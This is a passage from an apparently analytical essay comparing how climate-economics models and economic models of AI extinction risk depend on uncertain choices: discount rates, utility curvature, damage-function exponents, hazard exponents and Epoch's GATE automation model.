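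Pindyck sides with neither and calls ρ a "policy parameter", which policymakers choose and could even make negative. Financial and economic data suggest a ρ of 2 to 5 percent, but he doubts that data about investors and consumers should govern decisions across generations, or that economists have special authority on the ethics. If John saves to educate grandchildren who are not yet born and Jane spends her income on sports cars, many people will think John is the better person, but that judgment does not come from economics.

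Pindyck is more willing to look for evidence about γ, and finds estimates from 1.5 to at least 4 in macroeconomics and finance. Since γ also reflects society's aversion to inequality between generations, he thinks 1 to 3 may be reasonable for policy. With growth of 2 percent, raising γ from 1 to 3 cuts the present value of a dollar a century from now by a factor of 55, almost as much as the gap between Stern and Nordhaus.

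When R is uncertain, the effective discount rate for distant damage is lower than the average of the plausible rates. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was skeptical of Stern's very low rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right one than they usually admit. Suppose 5.5 percent and 1.4 percent are equally likely to be right. A dollar of damage a century away is worth 0.4 cents today at the first rate and 25 cents at the second. The average is about 12.5 cents, nearly all of it from the low-rate case, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1 percent. Discounting at the average of the two rates, 3.45 percent, would give only about 3 cents.

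### What economists say when asked

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed people who had published on social discounting in leading economics journals. They asked for each part of the discount rate separately, as a global average for horizons of more than 100 years. Of 627 potential experts, 185 gave numbers.

| Answer | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
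| Time preference ρ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% |
| Curvature γ | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2 to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0 to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% |

The experts' preferred discount rates vary widely, but the experts agree more than Pindyck implies. More than three-quarters would accept a rate of 2 percent, and 92 percent would be comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent. In an earlier survey by Weitzman, answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent.

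Even so, a dollar of damage a century away is worth 37 cents today at a 1 percent discount rate and 5 cents at 3 percent, a factor of more than seven. The 2 percent that experts agreed on is a recommended rate, and 80 percent of them based their recommendations on a mixture of ethics and market forecasts. Many also did not simply apply the formula. When Drupp and colleagues used it to combine each expert's ρ, γ and g, the results averaged about 3.5 percent, well above the rates the experts recommended. In their comments, the experts mentioned uncertainty and the growing scarcity of natural goods, among other things.

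The survey of experts weakens the charge that the discount rate R is arbitrary, since it gives governments a defensible central value and a range to test. Pindyck can hardly object to the method, because he also wants to replace the modeler's own judgment with that of many experts. But he is still right that nobody has measured the correct rate.

### Curvature in the AI models

In Jones's first AI model, the discount rate ρ cancels out, but the best length of AI use depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ. With an extinction hazard δ of 1 percent a year and growth g of 10 percent, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts it from 40 years to 4.5.

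The calculation is short. Let today's consumption be 1. At γ = 2, the utility function is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where Jones chooses the constant 7 so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption today, as before. The value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption is u(c) divided by u′(c)c, which gives

v(c) = 7c − 1.

The planner stops when v reaches g/δ = 10, which happens at c = 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10 percent growth, consumption takes ln(1.57)/0.1 = 4.5 years to reach that level, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.045), or 4.4 percent.

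The number 7 is also the upper limit on utility, because 1/c cannot fall below zero however large consumption becomes. Utility today is 7 − 1 = 6, so the best possible future is only one-sixth better than the present, while extinction would eliminate all 6 units of utility. If ordinary growth stopped, a planner offered infinite consumption immediately would refuse any extinction risk above one in seven. In Jones's second model, the highest acceptable risk for such a singularity is half that, 7.1 percent, because ordinary growth would eventually supply half of the benefit anyway.

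Logarithmic utility is unbounded, meaning it has no ceiling. It rises from 6 to 10 when consumption grows 55-fold, and by another 4 with the next 55-fold increase. Utility is bounded whenever the curvature parameter γ is above 1, but the ceiling is much higher when γ is close to 1.

The table shows how quickly the answer changes, with δ held at 1 percent. The rows for 1, 2 and 3 come from Jones, and the others use his equations with values he did not report.

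| Curvature γ | Best length of use | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1.1 | 22 years | 9.3 times | 20% |
| 1.25 | 13 years | 3.8 times | 13% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 years | 2.25 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

Most of the drop in acceptable extinction risk comes as γ rises from 1 to 1.5, a range where economists disagree. The median γ in the survey by Drupp and colleagues is 1, which would mean accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction, while the mean of 1.35 would mean accepting about 10 percent. The experts surveyed were advising on public projects, where γ describes how much less a dollar is worth to a richer generation, and were not thinking about extinction.

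Someone who doesn't know γ can still choose between the two plans. Using AI for 4.5 years raises expected utility from 6 to 6.17 under logarithmic utility and to 6.08 at γ = 2. Using it for 40 years raises expected utility to 6.70 under logarithmic utility but lowers it to 4.68 at γ = 2. The short plan therefore gives a small gain in both cases. This holds only if δ is about 1 percent, since at 2 percent using no AI at all is best under both utility functions.

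### Wealth beyond experience

Better measurement of γ would be of limited help, because economists estimate it from how people save, insure themselves and take risks, mostly over modest changes in income. Over such changes, the utility curves for γ = 1 and γ = 2 are nearly the same. A 10 percent increase in consumption adds 0.095 to utility when γ is 1 and 0.091 when it is 2. But a 55-fold increase adds 4 when γ is 1 and only 0.98 when it is 2.

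Jones notes that US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870 and that living standards in America are about 50 times those in the least developed countries. But those gains bought food, medicine and education for people who lacked them, so we cannot infer from them what a further 55-fold increase would be worth to people who already live like the average American.

Assuming the same γ at every level of wealth hides this gap in the evidence. Suppose people behaved as logarithmic utility predicts up to ten times today's consumption, and as γ = 2 predicts beyond that. No observation below the tenfold level could distinguish this from logarithmic utility at every level, but the planner would stop after about 25 years instead of 40 and accept a 22 percent risk instead of 33 percent.

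With the order reversed, so that γ = 2 up to the tenfold level and utility is logarithmic beyond it, the planner still stops after 4.5 years. That decision depends on a rise in consumption of only 57 percent, well within historical experience, so the cautious answer in the first model requires much less extrapolation than the 40-year answer. The result for a singularity, however, depends on whether utility has a ceiling, which economists cannot determine from data on ordinary incomes. Under the reversed curve, infinite consumption again brings infinite utility, and the acceptable risk jumps from 7.1 percent to anything short of certainty.

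### Time preference when the danger is near

In Jones's second model, ρ does affect the answer, but much less than in climate policy. The next table gives the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction under the values of ρ chosen by Nordhaus and Stern, using Jones's formulas with γ = 2. It ignores births, so only people now alive count.

| Benefit of AI | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
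| 10% growth, same mortality | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Singularity, same mortality | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 10% growth, half the mortality | 25% | 48% |
| Singularity, half the mortality | 26% | 48% |

If mortality is unchanged, moving from Nordhaus's ρ to Stern's lowers the limit in Jones's model by about a third. In Nordhaus's climate model, a much smaller change in ρ tripled the SCC. Climate policy has costs today and benefits many decades away, so discounting reduces almost only the benefits. In Jones's model, extinction and faster growth both begin immediately and affect every later year, so discounting reduces both the loss from extinction and the gain from growth.

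Impatience is the remaining reason to accept the risk. People would still grow richer without AI, but later, and a planner with a high ρ is less willing to wait. A patient planner accepts less risk because they give more weight to the future that could be lost. As the combined discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk for a singularity that does not lengthen lives.

If AI halves mortality, a lower discount rate instead raises the highest acceptable extinction risk, from 26 to 48 percent. Jones's own example with very low discounting shows the same effect. Pindyck's criticism of climate models applies fully here. The same ethical choice about discounting can make a planner more cautious or more reckless, depending on a medical benefit that nobody can forecast.

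Time preference also matters more when the danger is further off. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner's planner tolerates a chance of extinction about four times as high if extinction would come after 50 years rather than immediately. Nearly all of the difference comes from their 3 percent rate of time preference (ρ), which reduces the weight of everything after year 50 to 22 percent of its undiscounted value. At Stern's rate of 0.1 percent, that weight would be 95 percent, and the delay would hardly matter. People who expect AI to become dangerous only late in the century therefore face much the same argument about discounting as climate economists.

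The weight on future generations depends on ρ, but ρ does not determine whether a larger population is better. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) assumes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and compares several ways of valuing the extra people. Adding up everyone's utility gives an acceptable extinction risk of 52 percent. Two formulas in which each additional person adds less give 36 and 8 percent.

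The 36 percent figure is unreliable. It comes from setting today's population to 1 and taking its logarithm, which is zero, so the people already alive add nothing and only population growth has value. harsimony treats this as a harmless change of scale, but the scale matters once extinction also has a value of zero. A planner still has to decide how to value people who might never exist, a question climate economists can usually avoid because they take the path of population as given.

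### How far the charge carries over

Pindyck's complaint about the discount rate thus applies to the AI models mainly through γ. When the danger is near and AI does not lengthen lives, a difference in ρ like that between Nordhaus and Stern changes the acceptable risk by a few percentage points. Using a different γ can change it from one in three to one in fifty.

Raising γ also has opposite effects on climate and AI policy. In most climate models, a higher γ lowers the SCC, because it reduces the value of protecting richer people in the future, but in Jones's models it makes the planner more cautious, because it reduces the value of becoming richer. Stern's γ of 1 supports strict climate policy, but in Jones's second model it would justify almost any gamble for a singularity. Nordhaus's γ of 2 supports a low carbon price and great caution about AI. This limits the freedom Pindyck worries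 about, because an economist who wants strict policy in both areas cannot get it by choosing one convenient value of γ, and would have to explain why the two decisions call for different values.

Jones has a good reply to the charge, because he makes the sensitivity his main finding. He lists the importance of curvature first among the insights in his introduction, returns to it in his conclusion, and reports results for several values of γ. This is close to the use of models that Pindyck approves of, which is to see how assumptions lead to conclusions. Pindyck's accusation of false precision therefore does not fit Jones's paper.

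But being open about γ does not settle which value to use. Jones leans toward values above 1, partly because many economists use them and partly because he finds the implications of γ = 1 "unappealing". Choosing a parameter because one dislikes the result of the alternative looks like the habit Pindyck condemns, but it has a respectable defense. In his criticism of Stern, Nordhaus quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who warned against fixing a discount rate before working out what the alternatives imply. If γ expresses a value judgment, people may reasonably revise it when they see where it leads. They can then use the model to find out what they believe about risking extinction for wealth, but not as independent evidence that the belief is right.

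## Damage functions and their counterparts in AI models

Even if economists agreed on a discount rate, they would still need a damage function to work out how much warming would reduce output. Pindyck argues that economists can at least draw on physics to estimate climate sensitivity, but that "we know almost nothing" about damage.

Models of AI growth and extinction have no damage function, because extinction leaves nothing to measure. But they contain other equations that neither theory nor data can yet determine. In some of them, changing an exponent can reverse the direction of the answer as well as change its size.

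### Drawing the curve

An IAM first projects what GDP would be without warming, then multiplies it by a fraction L(T), where T is the rise in temperature in degrees Celsius. In DICE, the fraction is

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²).

Weitzman proposed an alternative in 2009 that allows for greater losses when warming is severe:

L(T) = e^(−βT²).

The modeler chooses π₁, π₂ and β. With no warming, L is 1 and nothing is lost. Pindyck objects that no economic theory leads to either formula, or to any other. PAGE and FUND use more equations, but the added detail does not give them a better foundation. A National Academies table lists 14 categories of damage in version 3.8 of FUND, including migration and diarrhea. Pindyck notes that Tol, FUND's developer, introduced equations for such categories with the words "The assumed model is:". EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, found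 the US government's damage functions remarkably similar to the earliest ones, from the 1990s.

Modelers usually choose the parameters so that the curve matches common opinion about moderate warming. Pindyck says most of them set the loss at close to zero for 1°C, 1 or 2 percent of GDP for 2°C, and 2 to 4 percent for 3 or 4°C. Nordhaus supported his numbers with the IPCC's 2007 report, which put the loss from 4°C of warming at 1 to 5 percent of GDP. But the IPCC had taken that range from its own survey of IAMs, so the support was partly circular.

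Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010), in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, traced the damage curve in the 2007 version of DICE to a single estimate by Nordhaus, that 2.5°C of warming would reduce world output by 1.77 percent. With π₁ at zero, that gives π₂ = 0.0177/2.5² = 0.002838. The 1.77 percent includes 1.2 percentage points for the expected cost of a climate catastrophe and is net of a large benefit from people's enjoyment of warmer weather.

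The allowance for catastrophe originally came from a survey of experts in the early 1990s, and Nordhaus later raised it. Pindyck therefore goes too far when he writes that the DICE function is "made up out of thin air", since much of it rests on expert opinion, which is what he wants to use instead. But one estimate at 2.5°C gives only one point on the curve, which isn't enough to determine the exponent.

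### Quadratic or cubic

The exponent determines how fast damage rises with temperature. If the loss is

aT^N / (1 + aT^N),

then N = 2 gives the DICE curve and N = 3 a cubic one. To compare them fairly, a has to be recalculated for each N so that every curve gives the same loss at 2.5°C. For the cubic, a is 0.0177/2.5³, or 0.001135. At 7°C, aT^N is then 0.139 for the quadratic and 0.389 for the cubic, which makes the losses 12.2 and 28.0 percent. The table adds a fourth-power curve and Weitzman's exponential, fitted to the same point.

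| Warming | Quadratic (DICE-2007) | Weitzman's exponential | Cubic | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 3°C | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 5°C | 6.6% | 6.8% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| 7°C | 12.2% | 12.9% | 28.0% | 52.2% |

At 3°C, the four curves are within about one percentage point of each other, a smaller difference than economists can measure in world damage. At 7°C, the losses range from an eighth of world output to more than half. Weitzman's formula makes little difference in this range if it has to match the same estimate at 2.5°C, and the exponent on T matters far more.

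Ackerman and colleagues found no clear explanation for Nordhaus's choice of the exponent N = 2. With that exponent, warming destroys half of world output only at about 19°C, which is hotter than the most catastrophic scenarios. They show that with N = 3, half of output is lost at about 7°C. But they kept the coefficient a at 0.002838, so their cubic function already gives a loss of 4.2 percent at 2.5°C, and part of the extra damage comes from that higher starting point.

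The DICE manual defends a smooth curve without tipping points by citing a 2008 survey of such points by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and colleagues. As quoted in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), Nordhaus read the survey as finding that no critical tipping point would take effect within 300 years at less than 3°C of warming. Even on that reading, the survey supports a smooth curve only up to 3°C.

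Ackerman and colleagues report that raising either the exponent or the climate sensitivity alone has only a limited effect on DICE's optimistic projections, but raising both leads to severe losses and very rapid cuts in emissions. This makes sense, because the exponent matters only if the world gets hot enough for the damage curves to separate. PAGE, the model Stern used, draws the exponent at random from between 1 and 3, with 1.3 the most likely value. A later analysis found that fixing it at 3 would raise Stern's estimate of damage by 23 percent of world output.

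### Lost output or lost growth

In both formulas, this year's temperature lowers this year's GDP. Pindyck expects warming to lower the growth rate instead, because some harm, such as deaths and ruined ecosystems, is permanent, and because money spent on sea walls and air conditioning is not available for research or new factories. He also cites two statistical studies, one covering 136 countries and the other 147, in which higher temperatures were associated with slower growth.

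Small reductions in growth compound. If warming lowers the level of GDP by 2 percent, the loss is still 2 percent after a century, and it disappears if temperatures return to normal. If warming instead lowers annual growth by 0.2 percentage points, GDP is 18 percent lower after a century, and it stays that much lower even if the climate then recovers.

It is still unclear which of these is closer to the truth, and the choice has a large effect on the SCC. Moore and colleagues found that the odds of including growth effects or other lasting damage were about eight times as high for the highest tenth of published estimates as for the rest. Pindyck was right that this choice matters, but the evidence has not clearly favored his side.

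### Better evidence, wider disagreement

Economists have gathered much more evidence on damage since 2013. Nordhaus and Moffat (2017) tried to replicate Tol's earlier collection of global estimates and found many errors. They ended up with 36 usable estimates from 27 studies, preferred a quadratic curve, and warned that the data left out several important kinds of harm.

In the same year, Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner published *Few and not so far between*, a meta-analysis that corrected for duplicate estimates and omitted variables, both of which had made the damage curve too flat. Replacing DICE's curve with the corrected one raised the SCC three- to fourfold. A simple quadratic again performed best, according to the Carbon Tax Center's *showing the cost side of the climate equation in a new light* (2017). But the size of the correction depended heavily on how Howard and Sterner treated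 speculative estimates for warming above 4°C, where the exponent matters.

Kevin Rennert and colleagues (2022) used separate studies of deaths, farming, energy use and rising seas to estimate an SCC of $185 a ton, most of it from deaths and lost harvests. Researchers have measured these damages, so Pindyck's description of damage functions as pure invention does not fit this work. DICE has changed more slowly. Its damage curve is still quadratic, and in DICE-2023, which Lint Barrage and Nordhaus published in 2024, 3°C of warming reduces output by about 3.1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent in the 2007 version.

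Bilal and Känzig (2024) give a far higher estimate in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*. Most earlier studies compared countries in unusually warm years with countries in normal ones, and found that a lasting rise of 1°C lowers GDP by 1 to 3 percent. That method cancels out anything that affects all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead measured how world output changes after the whole planet has been unusually warm, for example because of El Niño or changes in the sun. They argue that global temperature, especially ocean temperature, predicts droughts, storms and extreme rain better than a country's own temperature does.

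In their data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a 1°C shock to global temperature is followed by a fall in world GDP per person that reaches 14 percent after six years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 22 percent. The extra warmth partly fades during that time, so they calculate that a permanent rise of 1°C would lower GDP per person by more than 20 percent. Warming of 3°C above preindustrial levels by 2100 would leave GDP per person 53 percent below where it would be if temperatures stayed at their 2024 level. They estimate the social cost of carbon at more than $1,200 a ton, compared with $149 when they apply the same method to local temperatures.

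The eightfold difference thus comes from one choice about which temperature to use. Bilal and Känzig have good reasons for theirs, and they checked that the result does not depend on a few years or on known economic shocks. Still, all 173 countries share one global temperature series, so they provide much less independent evidence than 173 separate series would. Their central estimate of the cost of 1°C of warming also rose, from 12 percent of GDP in the November 2024 version to over 20 percent in the January 2026 version. The SCC changed much less, falling from $1,367 to a little over $1,200. The Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus* attacked the first version for falling outside the range of earlier estimates. That is a reason to check a result carefully, but not to reject it, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has since published Bilal and Känzig's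 paper.

### The retracted *Nature* study

A much more influential study did not survive such checks. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used economic data for regions within countries to project that climate change would cost the world $38 trillion a year by 2049. With high emissions, the loss would reach 62 percent of world GDP by 2100, about three times the loss in similar studies. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had based its updated climate scenarios on the paper.

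Retraction Watch (2025) summarizes two critiques that *Nature* published in August 2025. The first traced much of the result to anomalies in the data for one country, Uzbekistan. Il Bo Live's *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto* reports that without them, the loss in 2100 falls from 62 to 23 percent. In the second, statistician Christof Schötz argued that Kotz and his coauthors had treated regions as more independent of each other than they are. Once he corrected for this, the results were no longer statistically significant.

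Kotz and his coauthors broadly accepted the criticism. They corrected the data and changed their method. The projected loss of income after 26 years fell only from 19 to 17 percent, but the range of uncertainty widened. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the three retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the Potsdam Institute announced that the researchers would submit a new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still does not account for strong correlations between regions that are far apart but economically connected.

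Even 23 percent is more than three times what the DICE-2007 curve gives for 5°C, so the retraction does not show that climate damage is small. It is more worrying that data from one country, with a tiny share of the world economy, could nearly triple a global estimate without the journal's reviewers noticing.

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, think such fragility is unavoidable. The effect of temperature on the economy varies from place to place and changes as people get richer and adapt. Statistical models have to ignore some of this variation because there is not enough data to estimate all of it. A few economic disasters or miracles can then dominate the result. When Curtin and Burgess replicated prominent studies, reasonable changes in method led to economically important changes in the estimates. They still see a case for cutting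 emissions.

### How much depends on the structure of the model

Moore and colleagues collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The median is $39 a ton and the mean is $132, because a minority of estimates are very high. Discounting accounts for 25 percent of the variation they could explain, the choice of model and the treatment of uncertainty about models for 24 percent, whether damage affects growth for 13 percent, and the numbers in the damage function for 6 percent.

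This redirects Pindyck's criticism more than it answers it. He concentrated on the discount rate and the parameters π₁ and π₂, but much of the modeler's freedom is in choosing which effects to include. A model with no lasting damage, no tipping points and no limit on how far money can make up for the loss of nature will usually give a low SCC, even if its developer chooses every parameter carefully.

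Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote these studies. The 48 who answered in full put the average published SCC at $60 and their own best estimate at $142. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap to missing features in the models. Moore and colleagues then used machine learning to give more weight to published estimates with the features and discount rates that experts prefer. The resulting distribution has a mean of $283 a ton, a median of $185, and a 5 to 95 percent range of $32 to $874.

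The reweighting is a sensible way to correct for what economists happened to study, but it adds no new observations of climate damage. The top of the range is also 27 times the bottom, which hardly rebuts Pindyck's complaint that the models can produce almost any answer. When Moore and colleagues combined the same survey with a regression instead of machine learning, the mean rose from $283 to $633.

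### Above 5°C

Pindyck's objection was strongest for extreme warming. In 2013 he conceded that made-up damage functions might not matter much at 2 or 3°C, where there was a rough consensus, "perhaps completely wrong", that losses would be small. For 5 or 7°C, he called putting numbers into the formulas meaningless, because nobody has observed an economy in the decades after that much warming.

Bilal and Känzig estimate that warming of 5°C by 2100 would cut welfare by more than half, but they acknowledge that converting their estimates to permanent warming assumes that the effect holds beyond the temperature changes in their data. Their model lets investment adjust to a hotter climate, but it cannot be used to predict whether ice sheets, harvests or governments would fail at some threshold. More years of data at 1.5°C would make the estimates for moderate warming more precise, but would not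 settle which damage-function exponent applies at 7°C.

Pindyck's concession about moderate warming has not held up. At 3°C above preindustrial levels, the damage estimates from DICE-2023 and from Bilal and Känzig differ by a factor of about 17. Many climate scientists also doubt that damage stays small up to that point. A report by the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker, covered in Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026), drew on the opinions of 68 climate scientists. Its lead author says they were unambiguous that economic models underestimate damage because they miss thresholds and failures that spread from one system to another.

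### The shape of the gain from AI

In the AI models, extinction reduces consumption to zero permanently, so modelers don't have to choose between a quadratic and a cubic damage function. The harder task is deciding how much richer AI makes people if they survive.

In Jones's first model, consumption after T years of AI is e^(0.1T) times today's level. Like the damage function, this curve extends far beyond the data, and its shape matters as much. Suppose instead AI solves the easy problems first, so consumption after T years is e^√(T/10) times today's. Both curves reach 2.7 times today's consumption after ten years, but after 40 years the first reaches 55 times and the second 7.4 times.

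In Jones's example with logarithmic utility and a hazard of 1 percent, the first curve leads the planner to use AI for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. With the second, the planner stops after 5.5 years and accepts a chance of about 5 percent. An economist who recorded only the end point of the first decade could not tell the two curves apart. Someone who measured growth every year could, since the second curve rises quickly at first and then slows. This makes the curve easier to measure than climate damage at 7°C, but the measurements would come only after society had started taking the risk.

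### Exponents in the hazard

A model also needs a function for the danger if it changes as technology advances. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress raises or lowers the chance that technology ever causes a catastrophe. They consider technology in general, with AI as one possible source of catastrophe. The paper extends one that Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020.

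One of their arguments is that the total risk over all time matters, not the risk in any single year. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology, and the yearly hazard depends only on the stage it has reached. If progress is twice as fast, the near future is more dangerous, but people spend half as long at each stage, so the total hazard they face is half as large.

But rapid progress may itself be dangerous, for instance because engineers have less time for testing. A simple model of this multiplies the hazard at each stage by g^m, where g is the speed of progress. The accumulated hazard is then proportional to g^(m−1), so doubling the speed halves it if m = 0, leaves it unchanged if m = 1, and doubles it if m = 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognize that acceleration can raise total risk if its direct contribution to danger is large enough, but nobody has data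 from which to estimate m.

Their other argument is about safety spending. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, the yearly hazard is

δ = k · C^a · S^(−b),

where C is the output of consumption goods, S is the output of safety measures, and k, a and b are constants. (He writes ε and β for the exponents.) Consumption creates danger and safety work reduces it. If society always devotes the same share of its resources to safety, C and S grow at the same rate, and the hazard changes in proportion to the size of the economy raised to the power a − b.

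An example with invented numbers shows how much that difference matters. In it, the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and the economy grows by 2 percent.

| a − b | Hazard over time | Total risk at 2% growth | Total risk at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | falls | 10% | 5% |
| −0.1 | falls slowly | 39% | 22% |
| 0 | constant | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | rises | 100% | 100% |

Faster growth removes much of the danger in the first two rows, but in the last row it only makes catastrophe come sooner. The small change from −0.1 to 0 turns a risk that society will probably survive into certain catastrophe.

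Society can avoid the outcomes in the lower rows by spending a larger share on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it would want to do this as it got richer, for the same reason that Jones's planner becomes cautious. Under good policy, the hazard therefore rises and then falls, as some pollution has done as countries got richer. Faster growth then brings the safe period forward. But if a is too far above b, even a society that shifts nearly all its resources to safety cannot reduce the hazard fast enough.

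The argument is useful against the assumption that slower progress must be safer, but it is a weaker guide to AI policy because it depends on favorable exponents and on a government that invests the right amount in safety. Competing companies may invest much less, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves treat policy failure as a case in which acceleration can increase risk. Pindyck's objection is also more damaging here than in climate economics. Nearly every plausible exponent in DICE supports a carbon tax, even if the wrong one gives the wrong price, whereas a wrong exponent in the hazard can lead a government to speed up a technology it should slow down.

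### GATE, an IAM for automation

The closest counterpart to DICE in AI economics is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, released it in 2025 and calls it an integrated assessment model of AI automation. That description fits because GATE combines a technical model and an economic one, and each affects the other.

GATE has three parts. In the first, investment pays for computer chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms. These combine into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. The second part converts effective compute into the share of human work tasks that AI can do. The third is a growth model in which people and AI perform tasks, output rises, and part of the output goes back into chips and research. Very rapid investment costs extra, which slows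 this feedback.

The conversion from compute to automated tasks plays the same role as the damage function in DICE. Economists can measure how quickly chips and algorithms have improved, but nobody knows how much compute would automate all human work, or how automation would progress before then. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, misestimating that threshold by a factor of one million shifts the date of full automation by six years, and by longer if compute grows more slowly.

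The growth model's results are also sensitive to a parameter, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose AI does half of all tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts, and the workers it replaces move to the other half. In a simple economy with only labor, output rises 2.5-fold if the elasticity is 0.25 and fourfold if it is 0.5. If the elasticity is 1, output becomes infinite because the tasks that people still do no longer limit it. Economists can estimate the elasticity from today's economy, but no estimate covers an economy in which AI does half of all tasks for free.

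Epoch offers GATE mainly for exploring scenarios and does not present its output as precise forecasts. Users can adjust the assumptions on a website and see how the results change. Pindyck accepts DICE for the same purpose. His charge of false precision would apply to GATE only if a government treated one run as a prediction.

GATE models automation, investment and growth, but it also omits the probability that AI kills everyone, so economists cannot use it to weigh growth against extinction. It could supply the growth rate g for a model like Jones's, but the hazard δ would have to come from another source. The hazard is also harder to learn about than growth, because a year without extinction is consistent with almost any small value of δ. Each year of AI use, by contrast, will show which tasks AI can do and how fast output grows, and economists can correct GATE accordingly.

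## Probabilities of catastrophe and the limits of simulation

Pindyck thinks the case for strict climate policy rests on a small chance of disaster, which could justify a high carbon price. At ordinary discount rates, he argues, the likely amounts of warming do too little damage, too late, to justify one.

How much the extremes matter depends on how steeply damage rises with temperature. Suppose warming has a 95 percent chance of being 3°C and a 5 percent chance of being 7°C. At γ = 2, the harm from lost output is proportional to 1/L − 1, where L is the fraction of output that remains, so losing half of output is about 32 times as bad as losing 3 percent. On DICE's quadratic damage curve, the 5 percent chance of 7°C accounts for 22 percent of the expected harm. If the curve is cubic but fitted to the same loss at 2.5°C, that share rises to 40 percent, and with a fourth-power curve it rises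 to 61 percent. Pindyck's emphasis on the extremes is therefore right if damage rises steeply, but nobody can check whether it does.

However, the SCC can be high without a catastrophe. Rennert and colleagues estimated it at $185 a ton using a discount rate of about 2 percent, and most of that came from deaths and crop losses that fell short of catastrophe.

### Feedback and climate sensitivity

Warming causes changes that lead to more warming. Snow and ice melt, for example, and darker ground absorbs more sunlight. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, showed that this alone makes very high climate sensitivity hard to rule out. Their formula is

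climate sensitivity = λ₀ / (1 − f),

where λ₀ is the warming from a doubling of CO2 without any feedback, about 1.2°C, and f is the share of the final warming that feedbacks cause.

In their illustration, f has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which are typical values from climate models. Equal changes in f produce very unequal changes in temperature.

| Feedback f | Distance from the mean | Climate sensitivity |
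|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | two standard deviations below | 2.0°C |
| 0.52 | one below | 2.5°C |
| 0.65 | at the mean | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 | one above | 5.5°C |
| 0.91 | two above | 13.3°C |

As f approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the warming grows without limit. A small error in f is multiplied by the square of the amplification, so if feedbacks triple the initial warming, the error becomes nine times as large in the result.

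Roe and Baker assumed that the feedback factor f follows a normal distribution. With their numbers, there is a 0.4 percent chance that f is 1 or more, which would mean runaway warming. They call this unphysical. The Interagency Working Group nevertheless used the same kind of distribution in all three of its models, fitted to the IPCC's summary of 22 studies. Averaging those studies gives roughly a 5 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C. Pindyck objects that even this assumes too much, because nobody knows whether f is normally distributed or what its mean and standard deviation are.

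Roe and Baker also predicted that better science would not narrow the range much. Their formula supports this for moderately high values. Halving the standard deviation of f from 0.20 to 0.10 leaves the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5°C and 8°C at 18 percent, but cuts the chance of more than 8°C from 16 percent to 2 percent. Better measurement can thus greatly reduce the estimated probability of the extremes that worry Pindyck most.

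### A narrower range

The IPCC's 2007 range for climate sensitivity, 2°C to 4.5°C, left a one-in-three chance that the true value lay outside it. In their commentary *Call Off the Quest* (2007), Myles Allen and David Frame argued that scientists should stop trying to narrow the range. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C, and in 2015 Pindyck cited research showing that the uncertainty had grown.

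The range has since narrowed. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of individual feedbacks, temperature records since the 19th century and evidence from ancient climates. It found a 66 percent chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6°C and 3.9°C. Under other reasonable assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3°C to 4.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

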